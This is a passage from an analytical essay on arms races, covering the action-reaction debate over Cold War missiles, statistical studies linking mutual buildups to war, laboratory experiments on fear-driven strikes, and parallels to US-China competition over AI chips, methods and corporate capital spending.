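The dispute over missile defence was largely about how the Soviet Union would react. Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense, argued that defending cities would achieve little because the Soviet Union could cancel the benefit by adding missiles, which would cost much less than the defences. He nevertheless announced a limited system in 1967, intended mainly to stop a Chinese attack. President Nixon redirected it in 1969 to protect American missile bases, and in 1972 the two superpowers signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited such defences. The only American site closed in 1976 after operating for a few months.

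Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, use the years after the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to test McNamara's theory. Their study, from the American think tank the National Institute for Public Policy, argues for modernising American nuclear forces. If American defences had been driving Soviet missile building, the treaty should have slowed it. Instead, the number of Soviet strategic nuclear weapons rose from about 2,500 in 1972 to more than 10,000 in the late 1980s. The treaty may even have freed money for missiles by sparing the Soviet Union an expensive competition in defences.

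But in 1970 the United States began to deploy missiles with multiple warheads that could each hit a separate target, known as MIRVs. By the mid-1970s its land-based missiles carried about 2,200 warheads, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), an article by the nuclear weapons analyst Pavel Podvig. The Soviet Union deployed its first such missile in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 land-based warheads a year. Much of the Soviet increase after the treaty therefore came from copying an American innovation. The American buildup does not show up in the country's military budget, which fell by 38 per cent in real terms between 1968 and 1978, largely because the Vietnam War ended.

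The 1972 arms control agreements also encouraged the switch to multiple warheads, because they limited missile launchers but not warheads. Huntington had predicted that limits on numbers would push competition into technology, and he expected this to reduce the risk of war. But accurate missiles with several warheads created a new danger, because they favour whoever fires first.

By the late 1970s many American officials feared that Soviet missiles could soon destroy American missiles in a surprise attack. Some forecasts predicted that the Soviet Union would have as many as 14,000 land-based warheads by the mid-1980s. Podvig concludes that the United States seriously overestimated what these missiles could do, and that this "window of vulnerability" never existed. Fear of it was nevertheless largely responsible for the American buildup of the late 1970s and early 1980s. As in 1909, a government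 was reacting to an exaggerated idea of the threat from its rival.

### The case against action and reaction

The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter made the best-known attack on the action–reaction theory in 1974. He argued that American planners had tended to underestimate Soviet deployments, contrary to the usual account, in which they assumed the worst, built too much and forced the Soviet Union to respond. He also thought that the superpowers had real conflicts of interest, so their arming was more than a shared mistake. His evidence refutes the idea that planners always exaggerate, but the forecasts of the 1950s and late 1970s were too high. A government that underestimates its rival may also still be reacting to it.

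The German peace researcher Dieter Senghaas doubted action–reaction explanations. He called the arms dynamic "autistic", meaning that each side responded mostly to domestic pressures and its own image of the enemy. Such pressures can come from factories that need steady orders, armed services that want larger budgets, or scientists with a new idea. Herbert York, a former director of an American nuclear weapons laboratory, blamed the arms race on "technological exuberance". Critics reply that many proposed weapons met strong resistance and careful study.

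Historians cannot settle the matter from what governments said, because leaders can cite a rival's arming to justify a policy they already want. In 1887, for example, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck used a French general's campaign for a larger army to push through an expansion of Germany's army.

The best evidence for domestic causes concerns the number of Soviet weapons. In 1979 Harold Brown, then secretary of defense, said of the Soviets that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." Trachtenberg and colleagues also cite a 1995 study for the Pentagon, which found that the Soviet Union responded to American advances in technology but built up its numbers mainly to meet the needs of a vast defence industry that depended on continuous production. If so, statistical tests for a reaction should have used measures of technology rather than total military spending.

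Trachtenberg and colleagues accept that the superpowers influenced each other, but reject the claims that the United States led the race and that American restraint would have ended it. The Soviet buildup of the 1970s is good evidence against the second claim. They also rely on interviews with former American officials, who can explain why the United States built its weapons but know less about Soviet motives.

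Some of their own examples are reactions. They explain American modernisation as a response to Soviet arms. They also say that American missiles deployed in Europe in the 1980s led the Soviet Union to give up its own intermediate-range missiles by treaty. Giving them up would be a Soviet reaction to American arms, but in the opposite direction from the one in Richardson's basic equations.

Supporters of the action–reaction theory can also point to evidence from the time. In 1965 American intelligence agencies judged that the large American missile force was almost certainly influencing the Soviet Union to expand its own. A Pentagon history completed in 1981 found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and rejected every simple explanation, including the idea that the Soviet Union was following a fixed plan. The United States dropped plans to defend its cities largely because officials expected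 the Soviet Union to respond with more missiles. Because the city defences were never built, this reaction does not appear in any count of weapons.

### Chips and methods

In AI, chips and data centres are somewhat like battleships. They are expensive, slow to build and possible to count, at least roughly. Advances in methods, such as more efficient training, are more like new weapons. They are harder to observe and can help the side with fewer chips, and rivals may soon discover them independently or gain them through spillover.

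Huntington's argument suggests that governments would find it easier to agree on limits for chips than for research, and that such limits would lead them to compete on methods instead. A country with fewer chips might also distrust a proposal to freeze chip numbers, as Germany distrusted Britain's naval proposals.

But his reasons for expecting technology to produce equality are weaker for AI. The Dreadnought made older battleships much less valuable, while a better training method can often run on existing chips, which makes them more useful. If one country has three times as many chips as another, the weaker country can match it by finding a method that needs only a third of the compute. Once the stronger country learns the same method, its advantage is three to one again.

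Huntington's argument also depended on the years between a weapon's design and its mass production, which gave a rival time to respond. A company that already has the chips can use a new method much sooner, so a short lead in methods might matter more than a short lead in battleship design.

Equality might not make the contest safer either. If Koubi's model applies to AI, two countries will spend the most on research when neither is clearly ahead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models competition over technologies, such as AI, whose use can endanger both sides. In this model, a state that is behind waits to use a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the rivalry is moderate or its own capabilities are weak. Spillover that helps the laggard catch up could therefore lead both countries to spend more, and the laggard to use the technology before anyone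 has learned to make it safe.

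## Do arms races make war more likely?

Richardson found that historians mentioned an arms race in their accounts of only ten of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. He suspected that they had missed some, because they rarely looked at whether military spending was accelerating. But even a complete count would leave out races that ended peacefully. Huntington's list of thirteen races includes those but leaves out hostile states that never raced, so it can't show whether racing made war more likely. Testing that requires comparing disputes that followed an arms race with disputes that didn't.

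### The first counts

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, made this comparison for 99 serious disputes between major powers, meaning confrontations that involved the threat or use of military force, to see which escalated to all-out war. He fitted a smooth curve to each power's military spending, calculated how fast spending was growing before the dispute, and multiplied the two powers' growth rates. He intended this score to be high only if both were arming quickly. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes with a high score, but only 3 of the other 71.

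Wallace concluded that arms races were at least an early warning of war and might play a central part in causing it. His article appeared while Americans were debating SALT II, an arms control treaty with the Soviet Union, and it drew much attention and criticism.

Critics objected that multiplying the two sides' growth rates lets a very fast buildup on one side make up for a slow one on the other. Growth of 30 per cent on one side and 3 per cent on the other gives about the same product as 9.5 per cent on both, although only the second case looks like a race. Wallace also never published his scores, so critics could not check them.

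Much of the disagreement came from how Wallace counted the two world wars, which supplied most of the support for his conclusion. He split each war into pairs of opposing states. In August 1914 Germany and Austria-Hungary went to war with Britain, France and Russia, which makes six pairs. Nearly all these powers had been arming, so this single outbreak could add as many as six cases of arms races that ended in war. But the six were not separate events, since Britain and Austria-Hungary, for example, fought each other mainly because of their allies. Splitting also adds pairs of states that began fighting each other when the war was already under way. Wallace's cases included the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, though both had spent years arming to fight other countries.

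Diehl (1983), in a reply also titled *Arms Races and Escalation*, recoded the disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970, using data from the Correlates of War Project, which catalogues wars and military disputes. He counted a mutual military buildup if both sides had raised their military spending by an average of at least 8 per cent a year over the three years before the dispute. War followed 3 of the 13 disputes with such a buildup and 9 of the 73 without one. (The percentages in Diehl's own summary differ slightly from these counts.) The result did not change when he allowed for differences between the two centuries or for buildups by one side only.

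Diehl saw no apparent relationship between arms races and escalation, but with only thirteen races, he could easily have missed one. A later, larger count found rates of war of 26 per cent after a race and 8 per cent otherwise. If those were the true rates, thirteen races would lead to three or four wars on average, and Diehl found three. A standard significance test on a sample of this size would miss a difference that large about half the time.

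### Sample's test, worked by hand

In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) tried to settle the debate by applying two of the critics' measures of an arms race to the different sets of disputes that earlier researchers had used. In every combination, disputes were significantly more likely to end in war if both sides had been arming. One of her tests used Diehl's measure and 257 disputes between major states. War followed 14 of the 53 disputes with a mutual buildup (26 per cent) and 17 of the 204 without one (8 per cent).

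A chi-squared test measures how far such counts are from those expected if arms races and war were unrelated. Of the 257 disputes, 31 ended in war. If arms races made no difference, the same proportion of the 53 disputes with a buildup should have ended in war, which is 53 × 31/257, or about 6.4. For each of the four combinations, the test squares the difference between the observed and expected counts, then divides by the expected count.

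| Outcome | Observed | Expected | (Observed − expected)² ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildup, war | 14 | 6.4 | 9.05 |
| Buildup, no war | 39 | 46.6 | 1.24 |
| No buildup, war | 17 | 24.6 | 2.35 |
| No buildup, no war | 187 | 179.4 | 0.32 |

The last column adds up to about 13. For a table of this size, researchers usually call a total above 3.84 statistically significant, because chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 per cent of the time. A total of 13 would occur by chance only about three times in ten thousand. Diehl's counts give a total of 1.06, which is below the threshold for significance.

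The test assumes that the cases are independent, which is another reason splitting the world wars matters. Entering every case in Diehl's table four times would leave his percentages unchanged but raise the statistic to 4.2, so a result that could easily be due to chance would appear significant.

Sample therefore also removed the disputed pairs from the world wars. This changed her results only slightly, and in the opposite direction from what critics had expected. Wallace's method of counting the world wars may explain why his result was so extreme, but it does not account for the link between arms races and war.

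Sample also found that in many of the races Wallace and Diehl had classed as peaceful, the countries went to war with each other within five years. Counting those wars makes the races look more dangerous, but a fair comparison would also need to count wars within five years between states that had not been arming.

A newer data set, compiled for teaching statistics, covers 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals, which are states that see each other as threatening competitors. A buildup counts only if it began before the confrontation and was still going on, and a war counts if at least 1,000 people died in fighting between the two states. War followed 20 of the 95 confrontations with a mutual buildup and 180 of the 2,229 without one. The compiler warns that the buildup measure is provisional. The data set also has the old problem of counting a large war once for each pair of states,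 and the same rivals appear many times. The United States and Cuba, for example, account for seven confrontations between 1960 and 1986.

| Source | War after a buildup | War without a buildup | Share of all wars that followed a buildup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 88% |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) | 25% |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 45% |
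| Newer data on rivals | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) | 10% |

All four counts show a higher rate of war after a buildup. Wallace's aside, in the other three the rate was roughly two to three times the rate without a buildup, and most disputes that followed a buildup still ended without war.

The last column shows why Richardson could find arms races behind only about 12 per cent of wars even if races are dangerous. Most confrontations in the newer data did not follow a race, so most wars didn't either. If the 95 confrontations with a buildup had ended in war only as often as the others, there would have been about 12 fewer wars out of 200. Preventing every arms race would have prevented at most a small share of these wars, though this count treats the First World War and a brief border war as equal.

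None of these measures requires that the two states were arming because of each other. They also mostly leave out whether growth in military spending is speeding up, although Richardson thought accelerating races were the dangerous ones. Diehl's measure, for example, treats budgets that grow by 6, 10 and then 14 per cent the same as budgets that grow by 14, 10 and then 6 per cent, because their average growth is the same.

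### Disputes that never happened

Counting disputes biases a study against the deterrence model, which holds that arming restrains an aggressor. If deterrence works, the aggressor may never start a dispute, so a study that starts from disputes will include only cases where deterrence failed.

Suppose that, out of 100 pairs of rivals that are arming, 10 get into a dispute and 3 of those go to war. Out of 100 pairs that are not arming, 40 get into a dispute and 4 of those go to war. The arming pairs have fewer wars in total, but comparing only disputes makes arming look dangerous, because war follows 30 per cent of the disputes between arming rivals and 10 per cent of the others.

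Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, dealt with this by identifying arms races without reference to disputes. Among strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, those in an arms race had more disputes and were more likely to go to war. This is stronger evidence against deterrence than the earlier counts because the study could have detected deterrence if it had occurred. But the finding applies to rivals in general, so arming might still deter the most aggressive states while provoking others.

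*Arms Races and the Opportunity for Peace* presents a formal model which implies that arms races are neither necessary nor sufficient for war. The model also suggests that statistical studies are likely to favour the idea that deterrence brings peace. If so, the results of Gibler and colleagues are more striking because they went against that idea.

### Cause or symptom?

States that expect to fight each other have good reason to arm beforehand. Eritrea and Ethiopia went to war in 1998 after a mutual buildup that arguably began in 1996. That order of events is consistent with the buildup making war more likely, but also with both governments arming because they already expected war.

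Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers needed to find out whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. A direct effect might come from the fear that new weapons create. The political scientist John Vasquez has suggested a more indirect route, in which arming strengthens hardliners at home and leaves leaders with fewer peaceful options. The link is spurious if something else, such as a long rivalry, causes both the race and the war. In *Furthering the Investigation into the Effects of Arms Buildups* (1998), Sample largely welcomed Crescenzi and Diehl's comments.

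A spurious link between arms races and war could easily be as large as the one in the data. Suppose a quarter of disputes between bitter rivals end in war, compared with one in twenty disputes between other states, and arms races affect neither rate.

| Type of dispute | After a race | Wars | Without a race | Wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter rivals | 40 | 10 | 60 | 15 |
| Other states | 20 | 1 | 280 | 14 |
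| All | 60 | 11 (18%) | 340 | 29 (9%) |

War appears twice as common after a race only because bitter rivals race more often. The totals resemble the real counts.

Sample (1998), in *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik*, controlled for the issue in dispute, the two states' history of disputes, the balance of power between them and the burden of military spending on their economies. A mutual buildup still strongly increased the chance of war. She argues this is because leaders taught that strength brings safety see a rival's arming during a dispute as a threat and respond with riskier policies.

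Researchers disagree about how much of the link between arms races and war remains after they account for rivalry. Sample later separated disputes between rivals from other disputes, using three definitions of rivalry, and found that buildups made war considerably more likely in both groups. But in 2011 Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl, using Diehl's measure for 1816 to 2000, concluded that the link could not be understood apart from rivalry, especially "locked-in" rivalries, which have a long record of conflict.

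Gibler and colleagues studied only strategic rivals, so the difference between rivals and other states cannot explain their result. To check whether hostility was causing both the arming and the fighting, they also used a statistical model that separates the process leading to disputes from the one leading to war. Arming and fighting were still linked. But some rivalries are much more hostile than others, and leaders know things about a rival's plans that no data set records. If leaders arm more when they privately expect an attack, these controls will not remove the effect of that expectation.

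Arms races and wars may also have common causes. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* argues that fear alone does not explain well why races begin, because states should prefer to settle a disagreement before spending so much on it. The article treats a race as a costly way for states to learn about each other, and its tests suggest that races are most likely when stakes and uncertainty are both high. Those conditions also make it harder for rivals to settle peacefully. A race could be a sign that bargaining was already failing, or it could even help the bargaining by showing each side what the other is willing to risk.

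Arms races remain positively linked to war after most of these controls, so the link probably does not just reflect who the rivals were. But none of this research comes close to an experiment, in which some rivals arm and others do not for reasons unrelated to the danger of war. It is therefore much better evidence that arms races are a warning sign of war than of how many wars they cause.

### Smaller states and the years after 1945

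Most of the early studies covered only major powers. Sample (2002), in *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*, extended the analysis to all interstate disputes. She found that mutual buildups made war more likely between two major states or two minor ones, but not between a major state and a minor one. Disputes over territory were much more likely to escalate than other disputes under almost all conditions.

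Sample found no tendency for buildups to lead to war between major states after 1945, and the patterns for other states had also changed substantially. Nuclear weapons are a plausible reason, because they make war between major powers so destructive. But major powers have hardly fought each other since 1945, so even a real effect of arms races would be difficult to detect. The earlier figures are therefore a poor basis for estimating the risk of war between two nuclear powers, and the later record is too limited to show that arms races have become safe.

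### When arming is the best choice

In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) argues that a state can be right to arm, even if doing so provokes a war, if a buildup is the best way to protect itself given the dangers it faces. If the state had a better option, such as restraint or an agreement, the buildup is "suboptimal", and any race it starts makes war unnecessarily likely.

Suppose that arming would raise a state's risk of war from 20 to 30 per cent but reduce its chance of losing that war from 75 to 20 per cent. Its overall risk of defeat would fall from 15 to 6 per cent, even though a statistical study would correctly find that arming made war more likely. If its leaders cared more about avoiding war than about avoiding defeat, they might still prefer not to arm.

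Despite this argument, Glaser is critical of most arms races. His cases include the German navy before 1914, the German army from 1912 to 1914, the Japanese and American navies between the world wars, and the American nuclear arsenal in the Cold War. According to Pankratz's review of *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser finds that nearly all the states he studied armed in ways that reduced their own security. In these cases, then, governments' bad choices added to the danger they already faced.

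These judgements depend on estimating what would have happened if a government had acted differently, which is hard to test. Pankratz finds the argument coherent but doubts that historical examples can guide policy. He also points out that it assumes great powers of similar strength and explains little about small or medium-sized states.

### Military spending and conflict since 1948

The largest recent study, *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), finds no sign that military spending leads to conflict in the short run. It covers 161 countries over 75 years and counts an armed conflict whenever fighting that involved at least one government killed 25 or more people in a year. Countries were in conflict in 26 per cent of the years studied, mostly against rebels, and in conflict with another state in only 3 per cent.

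Benmelech and Monteiro compared each country with itself in other years, removed trends that affected all countries, and found almost no relation between higher military spending and conflict in the same year. They argue that spending is unlikely to make conflict more likely, because governments often arm when they expect trouble, which should make spending look more dangerous than it is. But the short-run estimate was positive in data that stop before 1997. It had been falling since the 1970s, as civil wars became a larger share of all conflicts.

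Over longer periods, they found a modest fall in conflict. A 12 per cent increase in military spending, about the average yearly change in either direction, was associated with a 0.6 percentage point fall in the chance of conflict about 15 years later. Ten such increases in a row would lower the chance by about 8 per cent of its average level.

The long-run fall came entirely from conflicts within countries. In this part of the study, spending had no discernible effect on conflict between states. The fall was also larger in democracies, and the estimated risk rose slightly in autocracies. Benmelech and Monteiro suggest that democracies are less likely to arm for aggression, so their buildups deter more and provoke less.

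They also tested whether the combined military spending of two countries affected later conflict between them, which is closer to research on arms races. Combined spending had no statistically significant effect on direct war. They found a deterrent effect only when they also counted indirect conflict, such as one country supporting the other's enemies. An 11 per cent rise in combined spending was then associated with a fall of about 5 per cent in the chance of conflict ten years later. Because that chance averaged only 2 per cent a year, the fall was about one tenth of a percentage point.

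The result also depends on which pairs of countries they include. Benmelech and Monteiro kept only pairs that had at least one direct or indirect conflict between 1948 and 2023, since spending by Nigeria and Chile, for example, has little bearing on whether they will fight each other. This restriction also removes any hostile pair that deterrence kept at peace for the whole period. When they included every pair, the effect was no longer significant.

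Joint spending is also a poor measure of an arms race. The combined spending of the United States and a small rival would rise sharply if only the United States rearmed, but would barely change if the rival doubled its budget. Wallace's index had faults, but he was trying to find cases in which both sides were arming fast.

Benmelech and Monteiro do not refute Wallace, because they answer a different question. Wallace asked whether a dispute between two major powers was more likely to become a war if both had been arming rapidly. Benmelech and Monteiro ask whether spending more changes a country's chance of being in any armed conflict years later, most of which are internal. A government could deter rebels by enlarging its army and still make its next crisis with a rival more likely to end in war.

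Even if an arms race doesn't make war more likely, it may make a war deadlier if one comes. Richardson compared 15 countries in the First World War and found no sign that those with more arms beforehand had suffered less. In Benmelech and Monteiro's much larger data set, countries that spent more did lose fewer of their own people in a given war, but a 12 per cent rise in the participants' total spending was associated with about 1.8 per cent more battle deaths per year.

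## Laboratory experiments and surveys on fear and arming

Statistics on past disputes cannot show whether leaders armed because they were afraid or because they wanted something a rival had. In a laboratory, researchers can set up a game in which nobody gains by attacking, then remove the danger of being attacked and see whether people still attack.

### Striking first out of fear

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, designed a game of this kind. Two strangers each start with 1,500 yen and may press a button within 60 seconds. If neither does, both keep their money. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen, and the other player loses 1,000 yen and can no longer press. Pressing never earns money, so someone who presses is probably acting out of fear or spite.

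To tell these motives apart, Simunovic and colleagues also ran a version in which only one player could press. Almost half the players pressed when both could, but only one of 26 did when the other player could not. This strongly supports the spiral model's central claim that people with nothing to gain from attacking may still attack because they fear each other.

The fear was also reasonable. Let p be the chance that the other player presses, and suppose that each is equally likely to be first if both do. Holding back then earns 1,500 − 1000p yen on average, and pressing earns 1,400 − 450p. The game is a stag hunt, so pressing is better if the other player is likely enough to press, which here means p above about 18 per cent. If half the players press, pressing earns an average of 1,175 yen, compared with 1,000 for holding back.

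*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) repeated the two-sided game at lower stakes with 176 students at Hokkaido University in Japan. Players started with 1,000 yen and lost 500 if attacked, which raised the threshold for p to one third. Only 19 per cent pressed, which was below the threshold, so pressing was now a mistake on average. Fewer people may have pressed because they had less to fear, but the time limit was also shorter. Thirty per cent of men pressed, compared with 5 per cent of women, so the results of such games depend on who plays them.

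Both experiments also divided players into groups. The second grouped them by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Its players attacked members of the other group exactly as often as members of their own, and the first experiment found almost no difference either (32 and 29 per cent). Fear was therefore enough to cause attacks without any dislike of outsiders. But groups based on taste in paintings have no history of war, and real national hostility could still make attacks more likely.

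### Rockets and strikes

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, added an arms race to a game of this type. They paired 228 students at Monash University in Australia. In each of 12 rounds, a player earned between A$1.70 and A$3.40 from a lottery and could spend A$1 on a "rocket", which the instructions called a token. A player could also pay A$1.50 to strike. If the attacker had more rockets, the victim lost all past lottery earnings and 90 per cent of future ones. If they had equal numbers, both suffered this loss, and if the attacker had fewer, only the attacker did. A thirteenth round allowed strikes but no more buying.

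Rockets and strikes cost money and earned none. Players who cared only about money, and were sure their partners did too, would have bought no rockets and never attacked.

| Version of the game | Pairs | Pairs with a strike | Average spent on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29 | 13 (45%) | A$7.22 |
| Rival's rockets hidden | 29 | 3 (10%) | A$7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 21 (70%) | A$2.43 |
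| Half a rocket ahead, with trade | 26 | 7 (27%) | A$3.27 |

In the standard version, 12 pairs bought rockets in every round, stayed level and never fought. In the other 17 pairs, one player got ahead at some point, and in 13 of them the leader attacked, usually immediately.

In the standard and hidden versions, 82 per cent of those who bought rockets said they did so for protection, and fewer than 5 per cent said they wanted to attack. More players than this attacked, so some who gave another reason for arming, possibly protection, later attacked anyway. This is what a rival fears in the spiral model, although players may also have made their motives sound better than they were. Fear does not explain three of the 13 strikes in the standard version, which came in the last round, when the player with more rockets was no longer in any danger.

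The results also support the deterrence model. Arming kept the peace when both players did it equally, and before trade was added, the version with the least arming had the most strikes. Spending there was low partly because early strikes ended the race, but even the pairs that stayed peaceful spent only A$3.17 per player. However, the rules guaranteed that a strike between equals would ruin both sides, whereas in Intriligator and Brito's missile model, equal forces deter only if enough weapons survive the first strike.

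Hiding the rockets made strikes much rarer but did not reduce the arms race. In 16 of the pairs with hidden rockets, one player was ahead without knowing it, and none of these pairs fought. Secrecy can protect the weaker side because a potential attacker cannot be sure it is stronger, but it also leaves both sides paying for weapons they may not need.

A large lead seemed safer than a small one. Of the nine peaceful pairs in which one player started ahead, seven kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. Of the 21 strikes, 15 happened when the gap was half a rocket. But nine of those strikes came in the first round, when no wider gap was possible, so this comparison exaggerates the danger of a small lead.

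In the trade version, players could also divide A$7 each round if they agreed on the shares and neither had been struck. Most split the money equally. Trade made attacks more costly and also gave the players repeated experience of cooperating, so the experiment cannot show which of the two reduced the strikes.

*The Costs of Conflict* reports another experiment whose results support deterrence. Players first chose how heavily to arm and then whether to cooperate or fight. Cooperation was nearly a third higher when larger arsenals made fighting more destructive than when the damage did not depend on arms.

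Adding players can weaken this restraint. Kai Quek, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong (HKU), gave players a "nuclear option" with an advantage for whoever used it first. According to the summary on HKU's *Faculty members* page, pairs mostly stayed peaceful, but players were much more willing to use the option in groups of more than two. In a separate experiment on shifting power, Quek found that conflict rose sharply when players could not commit to keeping a bargain, while private information made no significant difference. A state that expects a rival to become stronger may therefore attack even if it understands the rival perfectly well, as some German generals wanted to do before 1914.

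### The perceptual dilemma

In these experiments, the researchers decide what each player can gain. To apply the results to governments, we need to know what governments want and what they think their rivals want.

The psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who spoke Russian, visited the Soviet Union and reported in 1961 that Soviets and Americans had very similar distorted pictures of each other. He called this a "mirror image" and warned that it could become self-fulfilling, according to *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a study published by the US Army War College.

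The psychologist Scott Plous expressed a similar idea in terms of game theory. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), he argued that the nuclear arms race was a perceptual dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a perceptual dilemma, each side would most prefer that neither arm, but believes that the other would most prefer to arm alone. Plous drew on a survey of the United States Senate, answers from people standing in for Soviet political elites, and public declarations by both governments.

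The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), as in the earlier games.

| First state | Rival | What both really want | What the first state believes | What the rival believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrains | Refrains | 4, 4 | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Refrains | Arms | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Arms | Refrains | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Arms | Arms | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

The real game is a stag hunt, so both states could safely refrain from arming if each trusted the other. But the first state believes that its rival will arm whatever happens, because arming seems to give the rival 4 instead of 3 if the first state refrains, and 2 instead of 1 if it arms. The first state's best reply is to arm, which gives it 2 instead of 1. The rival reasons the same way, so both end up with 2 instead of 4, and each sees the other's arming as proof that it was right.

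If we combine only what each state believes about the other's preferences, the payoffs for the four outcomes are 3, 3; 1, 4; 4, 1; and 2, 2, which are those of a prisoner's dilemma. An analyst who accepts each government's account of its rival will therefore conclude that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, even though neither government has those preferences.

If we treat the rankings as numerical payoffs, arming is the better choice whenever a state thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to arm. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, evidence that convinced each state that its rival was unlikely to arm could end the race by itself, though inspections and the threat of retaliation would still help.

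Plous's evidence is weaker than the game-theoretic reasoning. A senator risks nothing by telling a researcher that mutual disarmament would be best, and any government has reason to say so in public, even one that hopes to arm while the other side disarms. The stand-ins for Soviet leaders may also have repeated the official line. His findings fit both a perceptual dilemma and a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides claim to be peaceful. The Soviet Union's large buildup after the 1972 arms control agreements is another reason to doubt the perceptual dilemma.

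### American and Chinese respondents

Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Quek looked for the same misperception between the United States and China in parallel survey experiments, published in 2024. They found evidence of security dilemma thinking in both publics, with people failing to see how the other side might view actions that their own side considered defensive. Kertzer writes in *Research*, a summary of his work, that the pattern was especially pronounced among Chinese respondents.

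This supports the spiral model's account of how people misread a rival, but the experiments also cast doubt on a popular remedy, taking the other side's perspective. Asking people to do this changed the policies they preferred, often towards escalation. According to HKU's summary, this can happen when people see a threat to their identity or goals. Someone who imagines how Chinese leaders see Taiwan, for example, might conclude that those leaders are frightened and need reassurance, or that they will never give way and the United States should prepare to fight.

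Perspective-taking has worked better in some negotiations. Abbe describes a simulated arms race in which Canadian participants negotiated face to face with an "enemy" over several rounds. A participant who took the other's perspective tended to gain more, and when both did, the pair had larger joint gains and more peaceful outcomes. These are associations, and people already inclined to cooperate may have been more willing to consider the other side's view. Governments also cannot count on a rival to take their perspective in return.

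Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed people in both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They asked respondents to consider four facts that scholars expect to reduce fear: that defensive forces can be distinguished from offensive ones, that the two economies depend on each other, that nuclear weapons make war less likely, and that each side's actions also frighten the other. This did not easily reduce the threat respondents perceived.

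This suggests that fear between the two publics is hard to reduce with words alone, but it does not show that changing the facts would fail. Bell and Quek's respondents only had to think about economic ties, while the players in Abbink and colleagues' trade version earned money from each other and would have lost it by attacking. A new inspection agreement might similarly have more effect than a sentence about defensive weapons in a questionnaire.

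No published survey experiment appears to test whether news of a rival's AI progress makes people more willing to spend on AI or less willing to accept limits on it. Such a study could show some respondents a report of Chinese progress and others a report of similar progress by an American company. If both reports raised support for spending equally, excitement or fear about AI itself would be a better explanation than fear of China. The study could also test for a perceptual dilemma by asking respondents which outcome they want and which they think the other country wants.

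### From students and voters to governments

Critics often object that students and ordinary citizens do not make decisions about war. Kertzer tested this objection by comparing 162 pairs of experimental results, with the same treatment given to political elites and the public in each pair. He found that political scientists had exaggerated how differently the two groups make decisions. In a survey of members of the Israeli parliament, he and two colleagues also found that costly signals influenced how both legislators and the public judged a state's resolve. The legislators' views on foreign policy affected how credible they found the signals more than their political or military experience did.

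Leaders also decide with the help of advisers, but the group may not correct its members' biases. In three large experiments, Kertzer and other colleagues found that groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases that favour hawkish policies. In a later experiment, groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and revised them less in response to new information. A concession meant to reassure a rival could therefore have less effect on a committee than on a single leader.

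Time pressure may also make firmness more attractive. Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that people reach for the deterrence model by intuition but favour diplomacy and cooperation when they think carefully. They support this with an experiment on time pressure, a survey, an analysis of Cold War texts by American officials and a case study of Ronald Reagan. If they are right, leaders' preference for deterrence in a crisis is poor evidence that the rival is aggressive, though their intuition can still be correct.

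Even if elites respond to a treatment much as the public does, the average response may not predict what a particular government will do. Kertzer and three colleagues examined 2,685 foreign policy discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the discussion, even after the researchers accounted for the president's own views. Two governments facing the same rival and the same evidence could therefore respond differently because different advisers took part in the discussions.

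## AI spending, compute and capability in the United States and China

Private companies pay for most of the AI buildup in both countries, so the best public measure is their capital spending, which covers data centres, chips and other lasting equipment. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The four companies also raised their annual spending plans during the year. The table gives those plans in billions of dollars.

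| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 |

Chang (2026) reports in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* that the total is nearly three times what the four companies spent two years earlier.

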